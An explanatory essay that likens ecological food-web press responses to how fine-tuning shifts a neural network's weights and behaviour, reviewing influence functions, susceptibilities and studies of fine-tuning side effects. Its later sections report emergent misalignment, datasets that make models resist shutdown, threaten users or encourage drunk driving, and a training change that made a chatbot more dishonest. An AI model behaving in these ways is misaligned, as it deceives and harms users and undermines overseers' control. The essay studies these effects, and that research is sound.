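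Better measurements of the matrix also cannot make up for the lack of an equilibrium. According to Heymans (2003), anchovy and sardine dominated the northern Benguela in the 1970s, its plankton-eating fish were more varied in the 1980s, and its connectance was higher in the 1990s. Exact measurements from the 1970s would have described a food web that no longer existed twenty years later. Averaging over longer periods only partly helps. If the number of young anchovy typically differs from its mean by 80% in a given year, two ten-year averages will typically differ by about 36% by chance. Plagányi and Butterworth note that a modeller who compares two decades may therefore see an ecosystem shift that did not happen.

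Interactions can also change with temperature, with the presence of a third species, or as the species evolve. Researchers can capture some of this by repeating measurements under different conditions, but the work grows quickly. A matrix for ten species has 100 entries, and if each entry may depend on the abundance of each of the ten species, the model needs up to 1,000 more numbers. Terry and colleagues report that including such effects has improved predictions for laboratory communities of microbes, but that the number of experiments soon becomes unmanageable.

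Ives and colleagues hoped that an interaction matrix estimated from one kind of disturbance could predict the response to another, such as a change in acidity or temperature, once laboratory tests had shown how the new disturbance affects each species directly. The Tuesday Lake experiments couldn't test this because they manipulated only fish. An interaction that contributed little to the response to fish would have been almost undetectable in the data, even if it would matter a great deal in a warmer lake.

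## Does a neural network have an equivalent of the community matrix?

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, averaged over the training data. Researchers also describe networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input or the task that a network represents internally. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It pushes on the weights throughout, and because the best value of one weight depends on the others, pushing some weights also moves the rest.

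The equivalent of the community matrix is the negative of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It leads to the same response formula, in which the matrix is inverted and effects along different paths can oppose each other. However, the Hessian is symmetric, which rules out some of the surprising responses seen in food webs, and in real neural networks it has no inverse.

### From a new training goal to a change in the weights

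Let w be the list of weights and L(w) the loss. If training has reached a minimum of L, the slope of the loss is zero for every weight. The Hessian H describes how these slopes change nearby:

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

Entry (i, j) is the change in the slope for weight i when weight j becomes slightly larger. Now suppose that training continues with an extra term and minimises L + hg instead of L. Here g is the loss on the fine-tuning data, and the small number h determines how much those data count. At the new minimum, the slopes of the two parts cancel:

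∇L(w) + h∇g(w) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes for all the weights. Differentiating with respect to h, starting from h = 0, gives H(dw/dh) + ∇g = 0, and therefore

dw/dh = −H⁻¹∇g

This is the press formula. In gradient descent, the simplest form of training, each weight changes at a rate of −∂L/∂wᵢ, which takes the place of a species' growth rate, so the community matrix A is −H. The new term adds a steady input of −h∇g, and multiplying that input by −A⁻¹ gives the same result.

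Most people care about a network's behaviour more than its weights. If φ is any measured quantity that depends smoothly on the weights, such as the loss on a set of medical questions, its response is

dφ/dh = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇g

When g is the loss on a single training example, this expression is called the influence function of that example on φ. A positive value means giving the example more weight in training would increase φ.

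### Three coupled weights

A direction can be uncertain even in a network with only three weights. The Hessian below is an invented example.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope for weight 1 | 1 | p | q |
| Slope for weight 2 | p | 1 | r |
| Slope for weight 3 | q | r | 1 |

The couplings p, q and r are all positive. Let the new term be g = w₂, which increases the loss when the second weight is large and so pushes that weight down. The first weight then changes by

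(p − qr) / det(H)

The determinant is positive at a proper minimum, so whether the first weight rises or falls depends on two paths. A fall in the second weight pushes the first weight up through their coupling, p. It also pushes the third weight up through r, which pushes the first weight down through q. Because every entry of −H is negative here, the weights have the same two paths as Higashi and Nakajima's three competitors.

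| | p = 0.2, q = r = 0.5 | p = 0.2, q = r = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct path, p | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Path through weight 3, qr | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| det(H) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Change in weight 1 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Change in weight 2 | −1.34 | −1.19 |
| Change in weight 3 | +0.71 | +0.45 |

The first weight moves in opposite directions in the two cases, as the consumer did in the omnivory web, even though each coupling has the same sign in both. In each case, errors of up to 7% in the three couplings don't change the predicted direction, but errors of 8% can reverse it.

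### How accurate are influence functions?

Ecologists have to estimate interaction strengths in the field, but a computer can read a network's weights exactly and, in principle, calculate every entry of H from them and the training data. The difficulty is that H has about 80 billion billion entries for a network with nine billion weights. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), calculating the required products with the inverse of H exactly is intractable for modern networks, partly because H is often ill-conditioned, meaning its eigenvalues differ enormously in size.

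Researchers therefore use approximations, which have let them apply influence functions to language models with 50 billion weights. One widely used approximation, K-FAC, ignores the couplings between weights in different layers. If the third weight in the example were in a different layer from the other two, K-FAC would set q and r to zero and predict a change of +0.21 in the first weight, whereas the true change is −0.09. An approximation can therefore predict a change in the wrong direction even when every weight is known exactly.

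Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximation methods, including K-FAC. They retrained small language models on controlled selections of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and examined which training examples most influenced grammar and factual knowledge. On average, these examples were relevant to the model's output, but they did not always have the property under study, such as a particular grammatical construction. The test covers only the most influential examples, so it reveals little about weak influences, where opposing paths may almost cancel.

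It also matters what the predictions are compared with. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar in language models, explains that influence functions approximate the effect of retraining without an example only if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it has a single bowl-shaped minimum. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape. For networks, they approximate how the existing network would respond if the example counted for more while other constraints kept the network close to its current state. They are therefore a poor guide to how a network trained from scratch would differ, but they may be a better guide to the effects of fine-tuning, which also starts from an existing network.

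### What symmetry rules out

The order of differentiation does not matter, so entry (i, j) of H equals entry (j, i). Two weights therefore cannot have effects of opposite sign on each other, as a predator and its prey do.

Symmetry also guarantees that training on the new term never makes that term worse. Its own response is

dg/dh = −∇gᵀH⁻¹∇g

which is never positive at a proper minimum. The same holds for a large h if training finds the lowest possible value of L + hg. The old weights already had the lowest L, so the new weights can only achieve a lower total by reducing g. In a food web, by contrast, a stocked species can end up less abundant. The guarantee covers only the loss on the fine-tuning examples themselves. Performance on new examples of the same kind is a different quantity and can get worse.

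Side effects between two datasets are also mutual. If giving extra weight to French text raises the loss on German text, then to first order, giving the same extra weight to German text raises the loss on French text by the same amount. One measurement therefore gives the response in both directions, although the shared sign can be positive or negative. Food webs lack this symmetry, since stocking prey increases predators while stocking predators reduces prey.

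### Flat directions and unfinished training

Wang and Murfet (2026) point out in *Patterning* that many different weight settings can make a network compute exactly the same function. For example, if two weights affect the output only through their product, doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the output. The loss is flat in that direction, so H has an eigenvalue of zero and no inverse. The same problem arises when two species in a food web have identical links, and modellers solve it by merging the species.

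Flat directions of this kind are harmless because the network's behaviour does not change along them. A direction that is flat for the original data but not for the fine-tuning data is a more serious problem. Moving the weights in that direction does not change the original loss, so the formula sets no limit on how far they go, and behaviour that the original data did not cover can change.

A common remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of H, which is equivalent to giving every weight extra self-regulation. In the three-weight example, damping of size d changes the numerator to p(1 + d) − qr. With q = r = 0.5, the predicted response of the first weight changes from negative to positive once d exceeds 0.25. The damping that makes the calculation possible can therefore determine the direction of the predicted response.

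The formula also describes an equilibrium, but fine-tuning usually stops before reaching one. In the same example, gradient descent initially raises the first weight by about 0.05. By then the second weight has covered roughly 70% of its eventual change, so an engineer might consider the training nearly done. If training continues for about twice as long, the first weight falls below its starting value, and it ends at −0.09. The consumer in the omnivory web reversed in a similar way, increasing before the predators had time to multiply.

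Very brief fine-tuning moves the weights only in the direction of −∇g. The change in φ is then proportional to −∇φᵀ∇g, which involves no inverse. Its sign depends only on whether the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, so the effect of brief fine-tuning should be easier to predict than that of long fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning often leaves out the original data, so nothing pulls the weights back towards a minimum of L, and they may settle far from where they started. A comparable press on a food web would also remove the interactions between its species. The equilibrium formula fits best when engineers mix some of the original data into the new data.

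### Reading the response from fluctuations

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, avoid inverting H by considering a cloud of possible weight settings around the trained ones. A setting w has a probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), so settings with a lower loss are more likely. Here n is the size of the dataset and β controls how widely the cloud spreads. The susceptibility of φ is the rate at which its average over the cloud, ⟨φ⟩, changes as the training data shift slightly towards a new dataset:

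χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Shifting the data makes settings with a low ΔL more likely, so the average of φ rises if φ tends to be high at those settings.

In the three-weight example, the covariances between the weights are proportional to the entries of H⁻¹. With q = r = 0.5, the first and second weights tend to be high together, so pushing the second down also lowers the first. With q = r = 0.4, they tend to move in opposite directions. Each covariance includes the effects of every path between the two weights, so no one has to trace the paths or invert the matrix.

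Ecologists cannot use natural fluctuations as simply, because a predator and its prey have a single covariance, but their responses to presses on each other have opposite signs. The shortcut works for networks because H is symmetric.

An influence function is a susceptibility in which φ is the loss on a test example. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, 2025) uses the covariance to calculate influence in networks with billions of weights and reports state-of-the-art predictions of retraining experiments.

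Using the covariance still requires a choice like damping. Baker and colleagues keep the cloud close to the trained weights by adding a penalty for distance, which for a simple minimum has the same effect as adding a constant to the diagonal of H. They sample the cloud by adding random noise to gradient descent. They say that the quality of this sampling is their method's main limitation, and that the effect of the sampler's settings on the estimates is still poorly understood.

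They tested susceptibilities on a language model with three million weights and 16 attention heads, the parts of the model that pass information between positions in a text. For each head, φ measured how the loss changed when only that head's weights varied. The matrix of responses to individual tokens contained a few strong patterns. The second strongest separated the heads of the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, from the other heads. For instance, after "the cat" has appeared once, this circuit helps predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. The same separation appeared in all four independently trained models, although it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either layer.

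In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a network to generate grids in which occupied squares form an unbroken connection from bottom to top. They predicted from its susceptibilities that sparsely filled grids would make this rule easier to learn. Networks retrained on data with more sparse grids learned it faster, and those retrained on denser grids learned it more slowly. In a second network, which simulated colliding grains, a susceptibility changed sign during training as the network learned to handle collisions. The direction of an effect measured early in training may therefore not apply later.

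### Choosing training data to get a desired response

Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation, a method they call patterning. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the mix of training data changes the measured quantities by dμ = χ dh. To obtain a desired change, they calculate

dh = χ†dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target. It multiplies weak patterns in χ by large numbers, so errors in those patterns grow, much as they do when an ecologist inverts measured net effects.

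In their first experiment, they used the induction pattern from the three-million-weight model. They made the relevant tokens count 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in training, and retrained the model four times at each setting. Induction heads almost never formed at 0, and they formed earlier and became stronger at 2 and 4. Models with normal training typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at 4 often had three.

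The second experiment was harder because it involved selecting between two solutions to the same task, which was to recognise correctly nested brackets. Wang and Murfet excluded sequences such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, from the training data. A network could then classify all the training data perfectly by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. Only testing it on the excluded sequences could show which rule it had learned.

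Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient to influence which solution training produced. This coefficient is low when a solution still works after many small changes to the weights. If two solutions have the same loss, training should in theory favour the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's, added similar examples to the data, and retrained 100 networks on each dataset.

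| Training data | Predicted change in coefficient | Calculated change in coefficient | Mean accuracy on excluded sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | – | 31% |
| With extra "almost nested" sequences | Rise for nesting solutions | Rise for nesting solutions | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" sequences | Rise for counting solutions | Fall in general, largest for nesting solutions | 50% |

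Both datasets changed the networks' behaviour in the intended direction, and all 100 networks learned to count with the "almost nested" sequences. But for the "almost equal" sequences, the coefficient fell instead of rising as predicted, and the dataset worked only because the coefficient fell more for nesting solutions. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction.

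Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model with nine billion weights. Reward models score chatbots' answers during training, and many score answers too highly for length and formatting. The researchers aimed to improve accuracy where style favours the wrong answer and accepted lower accuracy where it favours the right one. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points in the first case and fell by 14.0 in the second, while overall accuracy hardly changed. One side effect was lower accuracy on a set of safety questions, largely due to a small class of training examples.

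The same reweighted data also reduced the bias in models of the same family with two billion and 27 billion weights, and partly reduced it in a model from another family. This suggests that some of the response depends more on the data than on the network, so engineers may not need to measure every network separately.

### Do networks in the same state respond alike?

A network's response is worth measuring only if it is repeatable. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, examined this in a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. In copies of the network saved at different points in training, he tripled the weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero, for 200 steps. He then continued training and recorded how much the change affected the test loss. He repeated this three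 times for each copy, with different random selections of training data.

After 500 steps, the response was highly repeatable, with a reliability of 0.934 on a scale where 1 means all the variation comes from differences between copies. Truong then tested whether 15 measurements of a network's internal state could identify copies from separate training runs that would respond alike. These measurements improved the matches by 16.1% over using only the loss and the overall size of the weights. However, 30% of placebo tests, in which he shuffled the extra information between runs, did at least as well.

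Within one training run, the measurements did help predict how the response would vary. An engineer could therefore learn how one network responds without being able to tell which other networks share that behaviour. This finding is less encouraging than the reward-model result, but the two studies tested different things. Truong changed the training procedure and compared unfinished networks, while Wang and colleagues changed the data and retrained complete models. Truong's result also comes from one task and one type of small network.

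### Representations as competing species

A matrix with billions of weights is hard to interpret, so a smaller one whose entries describe how features affect each other would be useful. Ecologists can usually agree on which species are present, but researchers have no agreed list of the features in a network. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, sorted 780,000 tokens in context by their susceptibilities in a language model with 14 million weights, and found 510 clusters with recognisable meanings. Only half matched features that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a larger model of the same family. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing two models, but the division into features clearly depends on the method. Loop analysis can't be applied without a reliable list of features and the signs of their interactions.

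The units are clear in a few special cases. *Machine Learning as Ecology* (2019) shows that support vector machines, an older type of classifier, correspond mathematically to ecosystems that settle at a stable equilibrium. The training examples that determine the boundary between categories define that equilibrium.

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines a neural network that learned modular addition. Such networks place the numbers around circles, each with its own frequency. All the possible circles are faintly present at the start of training, but only three to five survive. More survive when the network has more dimensions in which to represent each number, which Ding and colleagues compare to an ecosystem with more resources. When they greatly strengthened one circle before training, it survived in nearly every run. A one-off change can therefore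 alter the network's final state, whereas a stable community recovers from a small pulse.

They first described the interactions between circles with an extended version of the Lotka–Volterra equations. The equations fitted the observed growth rates almost perfectly, but they had too many adjustable numbers, and the calculated course of training soon became unstable. A simpler linear equation worked better:

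dx/dt = Ax + b

Here x lists the circles' strengths, and A describes how the circles affect each other. Some pairs competed and others helped each other. At equilibrium, the response to extra input would again be −A⁻¹. But the matrix for the version with the fewest interactions had no inverse, so Ding and colleagues added 10⁻⁸ to its diagonal. That turns an eigenvalue of zero into 10⁻⁸, whose inverse is 100 million. The matrix reproduces the observed course of training reasonably well but would be useless for predicting the response to a press.

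*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives equations for the competition between frequencies within a single neuron. The equations are derived from the training process, not fitted to its results, and they show that the starting values determine which frequency will dominate.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) models two strategies that compete with and help each other during training. One is in-context learning, in which a network uses the examples in its prompt. It can appear early in training and later give way to the other strategy. When the researchers made a sustained change to the training data, so that the prompt included the same example as the question, in-context learning persisted.

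The most direct test of an ecological model at the level of features gave a negative result. In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) trained image classifiers on one task and then another, and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost on the first. Lotka–Volterra equations with fixed coefficients did not predict the features' behaviour better than simpler methods in any of 60 such task changes. The researchers also divided training into 330 short periods and found stable coefficients in none of them. A matrix measured at one point would therefore soon be out of date, as a 1970s food-web model of the northern Benguela is now.

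A coarser measure predicted forgetting much better. Before training on the second task, Dipu and colleagues tested how well the network's existing representation supported it. The better the support, the less the network later forgot, with a correlation of magnitude 0.72 across 20 pairs of tasks. The alignment of the two tasks' gradients, which determines the response to very short fine-tuning, had a correlation with forgetting of magnitude only 0.45. Plankton responses were also easier to predict for broad groups than for single genera. But all 20 task pairs showed some forgetting, so the study tested predictions of the side effect's size, not its direction.

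## How predictable are the side effects of fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning a chatbot on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described the best-known case, emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned chatbots on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the chatbots learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

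The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned on wrong advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every advice dataset caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. The researchers attribute the difference between code and advice to how they generated the advice, so it may not mean that code is safer.

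### Does the stated purpose of the code matter?

Betley and colleagues also trained chatbots on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for teaching. Neither these chatbots nor those trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. The side effect therefore seemed to depend on what the flawed code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

Later tests showed that the teaching context had hidden part of the effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that these chatbots still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without the teaching context. They also occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt began with "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", while the original chatbot gave none with the same prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes similar triggers in versions of GPT-4o trained on mixtures that included insecure code. Every coding-related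 opening the researchers tried made misaligned answers more common, and code templates generally had the largest effect. A test without such openings would underestimate the side effect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared the two kinds of training, using three random seeds for each, and found the opposite order.

| Share of misaligned answers | Insecure code | Insecure code for teaching |
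| --- | --- | --- |
| After 180 training steps | 1.8% to 4.3% | 4.5% to 7.3% |
| After 375 training steps | 2.3% to 5.3% | 6.0% to 8.0% |

The teaching version had the higher rate for every seed at both points. With three seeds, this would happen by chance one time in eight, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The teaching version also gave less coherent answers, so its training may have disturbed the network more overall. The result is too weak to overturn the original finding, but it suggests that a stated purpose does not reliably prevent the side effect.

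Side effects also occur in commercial development. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the system card for Anthropic's chatbot Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, on business-skills data had made it more dishonest. The problem came to light only after release. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company then left out a training component that covered business skills and robustness against adversarial agents.

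Leaving out the data reverses the press, so the side effects should reverse too. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, reports that Opus 4.8 was more honest but somewhat weaker in adversarial situations, and calls the missing training the likely reason. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the two versions may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of one component.

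### Can people guess a side effect from the data?

Researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test a theory of when such effects occur. Ye and colleagues therefore automated the search for more. They chose eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. For each behaviour, they searched for small datasets of about 150 questions and answers that looked ordinary but made the behaviour more common in a model with 1.7 billion weights fine-tuned on them.

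One dataset contains relaxed answers to everyday questions, such as how to use up a roast chicken or why we carry the one in addition. A model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could drive home, and 27 of its 80 test answers encouraged drunk driving to some degree. This may be partly because the training answers often reassure the user that a shortcut is fine, but the study doesn't establish this.

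The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets. Ye and colleagues kept the 6,575 that raised the chosen behaviour above its usual range and led to at least three test answers that showed it. They then trained five other models on each of these datasets. For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour became more common in all five models. This suggests that many side effects depend more on the data than on the model, as with the reweighted data that Wang, Donoway and Murfet transferred between reward models.

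To test whether people could predict the effects, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, 21 of whom passed an attention check. The researchers read examples from 64 datasets and picked, from the list of eight, the behaviour they expected each dataset to induce. Many datasets induced several behaviours, so any of those counted as correct.

| | Any induced behaviour | The behaviour the search aimed for |
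| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did somewhat better than guessing, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, did much better than the researchers. But anyone who always answered that the model would become more likely to resist shutdown would also have beaten the researchers. That answer would have been right at least 67% of the time, because 43 of the 64 datasets had this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer in 64 of the 82 trials in which it missed the intended behaviour, and 44 of those answers counted as correct.

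Ye and colleagues think that almost any fine-tuning on their datasets makes the small model more willing to discuss shutdown, whereas before it had often given standard disclaimers. A forecaster can learn this general effect without understanding any individual dataset, so the scores for the intended behaviour are better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted something specific from the data.

These figures are not success rates for ordinary training data, because Ye and colleagues selected datasets that had a side effect, and much of their search also favoured datasets whose side effects were hard to guess. They then chose equal numbers of datasets that none, one, two or all three of their automated auditors had predicted correctly. Researchers scored 24 points above chance on the easiest group and 5 points above on the hardest, so a different mix would have changed their average. The results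 also don't show how often ordinary datasets have side effects worth worrying about.

Many of the effects were small. With one dataset for threatening the user, only 3 of 96 test answers contained any threat. Some effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training, so even a perfect reader of the data could not have predicted every result.

### Can the untrained network show what will happen?

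Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict side effects by simulating the training inside the network. They ran the training examples through the original model and averaged its internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then multiplied this average by a factor α and added it to the activations while the model answered test questions. The method takes about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning.

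Their datasets were generated to pass on a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, but appeared unrelated to any of them. The table shows how often a model with 14 billion weights named each as its favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
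| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

Three of the four predictions have the right direction, though the one for Reagan greatly underestimates the change. The method also greatly underestimated the change for pandas in a model with 32 billion weights, predicting 23% when the researchers measured 63%. For New York, the method predicted that the model would name the city more often, but the model almost stopped naming it.

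Fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no hidden preference, lowered the rate even further than the New York data did, to 0.8%. Compared with that control, the New York data raised the rate by 2.6 percentage points. The method may therefore have correctly predicted the effect specific to the New York data but missed a much larger effect of fine-tuning in general.

The results for harmful requests are also less impressive than they look. The original model gave unsafe answers 40.8% of the time. Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on four datasets, and each raised the rate by 1 to 7 points. The method predicted all four increases. But across these four cases and the four favourites, always predicting an increase would have got seven of the eight directions right, as many as the method did. Secure code also raised the unsafe rate to 47.9%, compared with 45.4% for insecure code, although Betley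 and colleagues had found broad misalignment only with insecure code. The two studies used different models and tests.

The choice of α is another problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" meant the highest rate, the method could never predict a decrease, because α = 0 reproduces the original model. In a separate test with four training examples, the predicted preference for Reagan was 15.6% at α = 1 and 17.6% at α = 2, but 0% at α = 3, where the model began to produce nonsense. The direction of the prediction thus depended on α, which nobody had derived from the training process.

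### Finding side effects after training

Engineers can also compare a network before and after fine-tuning. In *Reviving Your Mneme*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-coder, which describes the activations of both versions with one shared list of features. They measured which features had become stronger or weaker, and used a language model to describe these features and sort them by subject. The method works without the fine-tuning data, but it can only detect side effects that have already happened.

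The first test used three models that had lost some general knowledge when researchers removed their knowledge of dangerous weapons. The method identified the affected subjects with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random choices.

The method worked less well for emergent misalignment. The results table gives an accuracy of 68.2%, though the introduction gives 50%. The table also gives a precision of 100% and a recall equal to the accuracy, which together imply that the test contained only affected categories. If so, flagging every category would have scored 100%, and the test shows how many known problems the method finds but not how many false alarms it raises.

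Susceptibilities can also help locate the cause of a side effect. After Wang, Donoway and Murfet reduced their reward model's bias towards long answers, the model became much worse at judging answers to questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. In comparisons where style favoured the right answer, its accuracy on these questions fell from 96% to 52%, close to guessing.

The researchers traced most of the damage to 2,112 of the 74,508 training pairs. In these pairs, the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Such pairs teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals, but they also teach it to favour longer answers. The calculation had therefore cut their average weight to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. About a quarter of them had negative weights. The researchers swapped the labels on those pairs, which trained the model to prefer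 the refusal.

When Wang, Donoway and Murfet restored the weights of these pairs to 1 and trained again, accuracy fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the bias correction worked as well as before. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the suspected cause and the side effect shrank.

### When training seems to backfire

Some kinds of training appear to push a network away from what they reward. In direct preference optimisation, a network learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the original network. This can happen even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Other answers then become more likely. This is known as likelihood displacement.

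An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network can respond to a dangerous request with a curt refusal (warmth 0), a friendly refusal (warmth 1) or a very friendly answer that complies (warmth 2). Engineers train it to prefer the friendly refusal to the curt one. These two differ only in warmth, so the training can only teach the network to be warmer. If training adds δ to an answer's score for each unit of warmth, each answer's probability is multiplied by e^(δ × warmth), and then all three are rescaled to add up to 100%.

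| δ | Friendly refusal (preferred) | Curt refusal (rejected) | Very friendly compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 25% | 34% |
| 1 | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| 2 | 21% | 3% | 76% |

Training improves the loss in every row, because the preferred answer keeps becoming more likely relative to the rejected one. The guarantee from the previous section, that training on a new term never makes that term worse, therefore still holds. The engineers get an unwanted result because the loss measures a ratio, while they care about a probability.

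Training also has two opposing effects on the preferred answer, because it raises both that answer's score and a competitor's. The first effect is slightly larger initially, because the preferred answer is warmer than the average answer (1 compared with 0.8). As compliance becomes more common, the average warmth rises above 1, and further training reduces the probability of the preferred answer. If the network had initially complied 40% of the time and given each refusal 30% of the time, the average would have been 1.1 and the preferred answer's probability would have fallen from the start.

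Inoculation prompting deliberately uses another apparent reversal. Engineers train the network on examples that include an instruction to show an unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the network. The trait appears less often than if they had trained the network on the same answers without the instruction. Training on insecure code requested for teaching works similarly, because the flaws are part of the request.

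The proposed mechanism is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising during training. The push on an answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network already gives to that answer. If an instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the push shrinks to one-ninth of its size. The network has less to learn, and part of what it learns may apply only when a similar instruction is present. This second point fits the finding that mentioning a cybersecurity class triggered misaligned answers.

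A weaker push cannot be the whole explanation, because *Inoculation Prompting* reports that the chatbots still wrote insecure code. They learned the narrow skill but applied the broader behaviour less widely. The request may have given a harmless reason for the flaws, leaving nothing in the data that favoured a generally malicious assistant.

Whether this counts as a reversal also depends on the baseline, so any prediction about direction needs a specified baseline. Inoculation lowers the trait relative to training without the instruction, but not necessarily relative to the original model. In the New York case, the hidden preference lowered the rate relative to the original model but raised it relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

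### What causes a surprising side effect?

The remedy for a surprising side effect depends on its cause. If the network has paths with opposing effects of similar strength, more precise measurements would help. If the response runs through a feature that nobody listed, the forecaster needs to include more features. If the training moved the network too far for a linear calculation, engineers need smaller steps or a nonlinear model.

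To show that opposed paths are responsible, researchers would have to measure both and find that they nearly cancel, or block one and find that the other then determines the outcome. None of these studies does either. Restoring the 2,112 training pairs comes closest, because it blocked one route by which the data damaged the reward model. Accuracy still fell, so some of the damage came by other routes, but no opposing effect appeared. In the New York case, the two effects had opposite signs but very different sizes, roughly −75 and +3 points, so measuring the smaller one more precisely would not have corrected the forecast.

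The evidence for unlisted features is better. Wang, Donoway and Murfet first specified the change they wanted using three quantities: the reward model's average losses on comparisons where style favoured the right answer, the wrong answer, or neither. These averages combined all subjects, so improvements in some subjects could mask a large deterioration in another. When the researchers specified 15 quantities, one for each subject and type of comparison, the fall on harmless questions shrank from 44 points to 1.7. Lake models with a single group for all algae failed for a similar reason. However, the new target also changed the strength of the intervention, so the longer list may not explain all of the improvement. Accuracy on a separate benchmark also fell further with the new target, by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

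Emergent misalignment may also involve an unlisted feature, such as a representation of a malicious persona that training on insecure code strengthens. Ye and colleagues note that some researchers attribute surprising side effects to such personas, while others attribute them to ordinary learning from the data or to the geometry of the network's internal representations.

A step that is too large is easier to diagnose. Researchers can repeat the training with a tenth of the change and check whether the response is about a tenth as large and in the same direction. If the direction is different, the linear account fails at the larger step, as in the warmth example. Wang, Donoway and Murfet calculated that the changes they asked for were about as large as the losses, far beyond the range where a linear calculation is reliable. The calculated direction was still useful, but they say this is an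 observation that does not follow from the theory.

The collection of 6,575 datasets shows which datasets made a behaviour more common, but not how they did so or whether less of the same data would have had the same effect. It therefore cannot separate these explanations on its own. Researchers could still use it as a starting point and retrain on half of a dataset or remove a suspected feature to see what changes.

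### Does predicting a behaviour test the direction of a response?

Predicting which behaviour will appear is a different task from predicting whether a given quantity will rise or fall. Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that made the chosen behaviour more common, so the direction was known in advance. The ecological equivalent would be to show biologists only the presses that increased the abundance of at least one of eight species and ask them to name a species that increased. They could do well at this without being able to predict any decreases.

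Many of the behaviours also had little room to decrease. A chatbot that never threatens its users can't threaten them less often after fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment has the same limitation, because its rate starts near zero. Correctly forecasting an increase in these cases is therefore little evidence that the forecaster could have predicted the outcome if effects had opposed each other.

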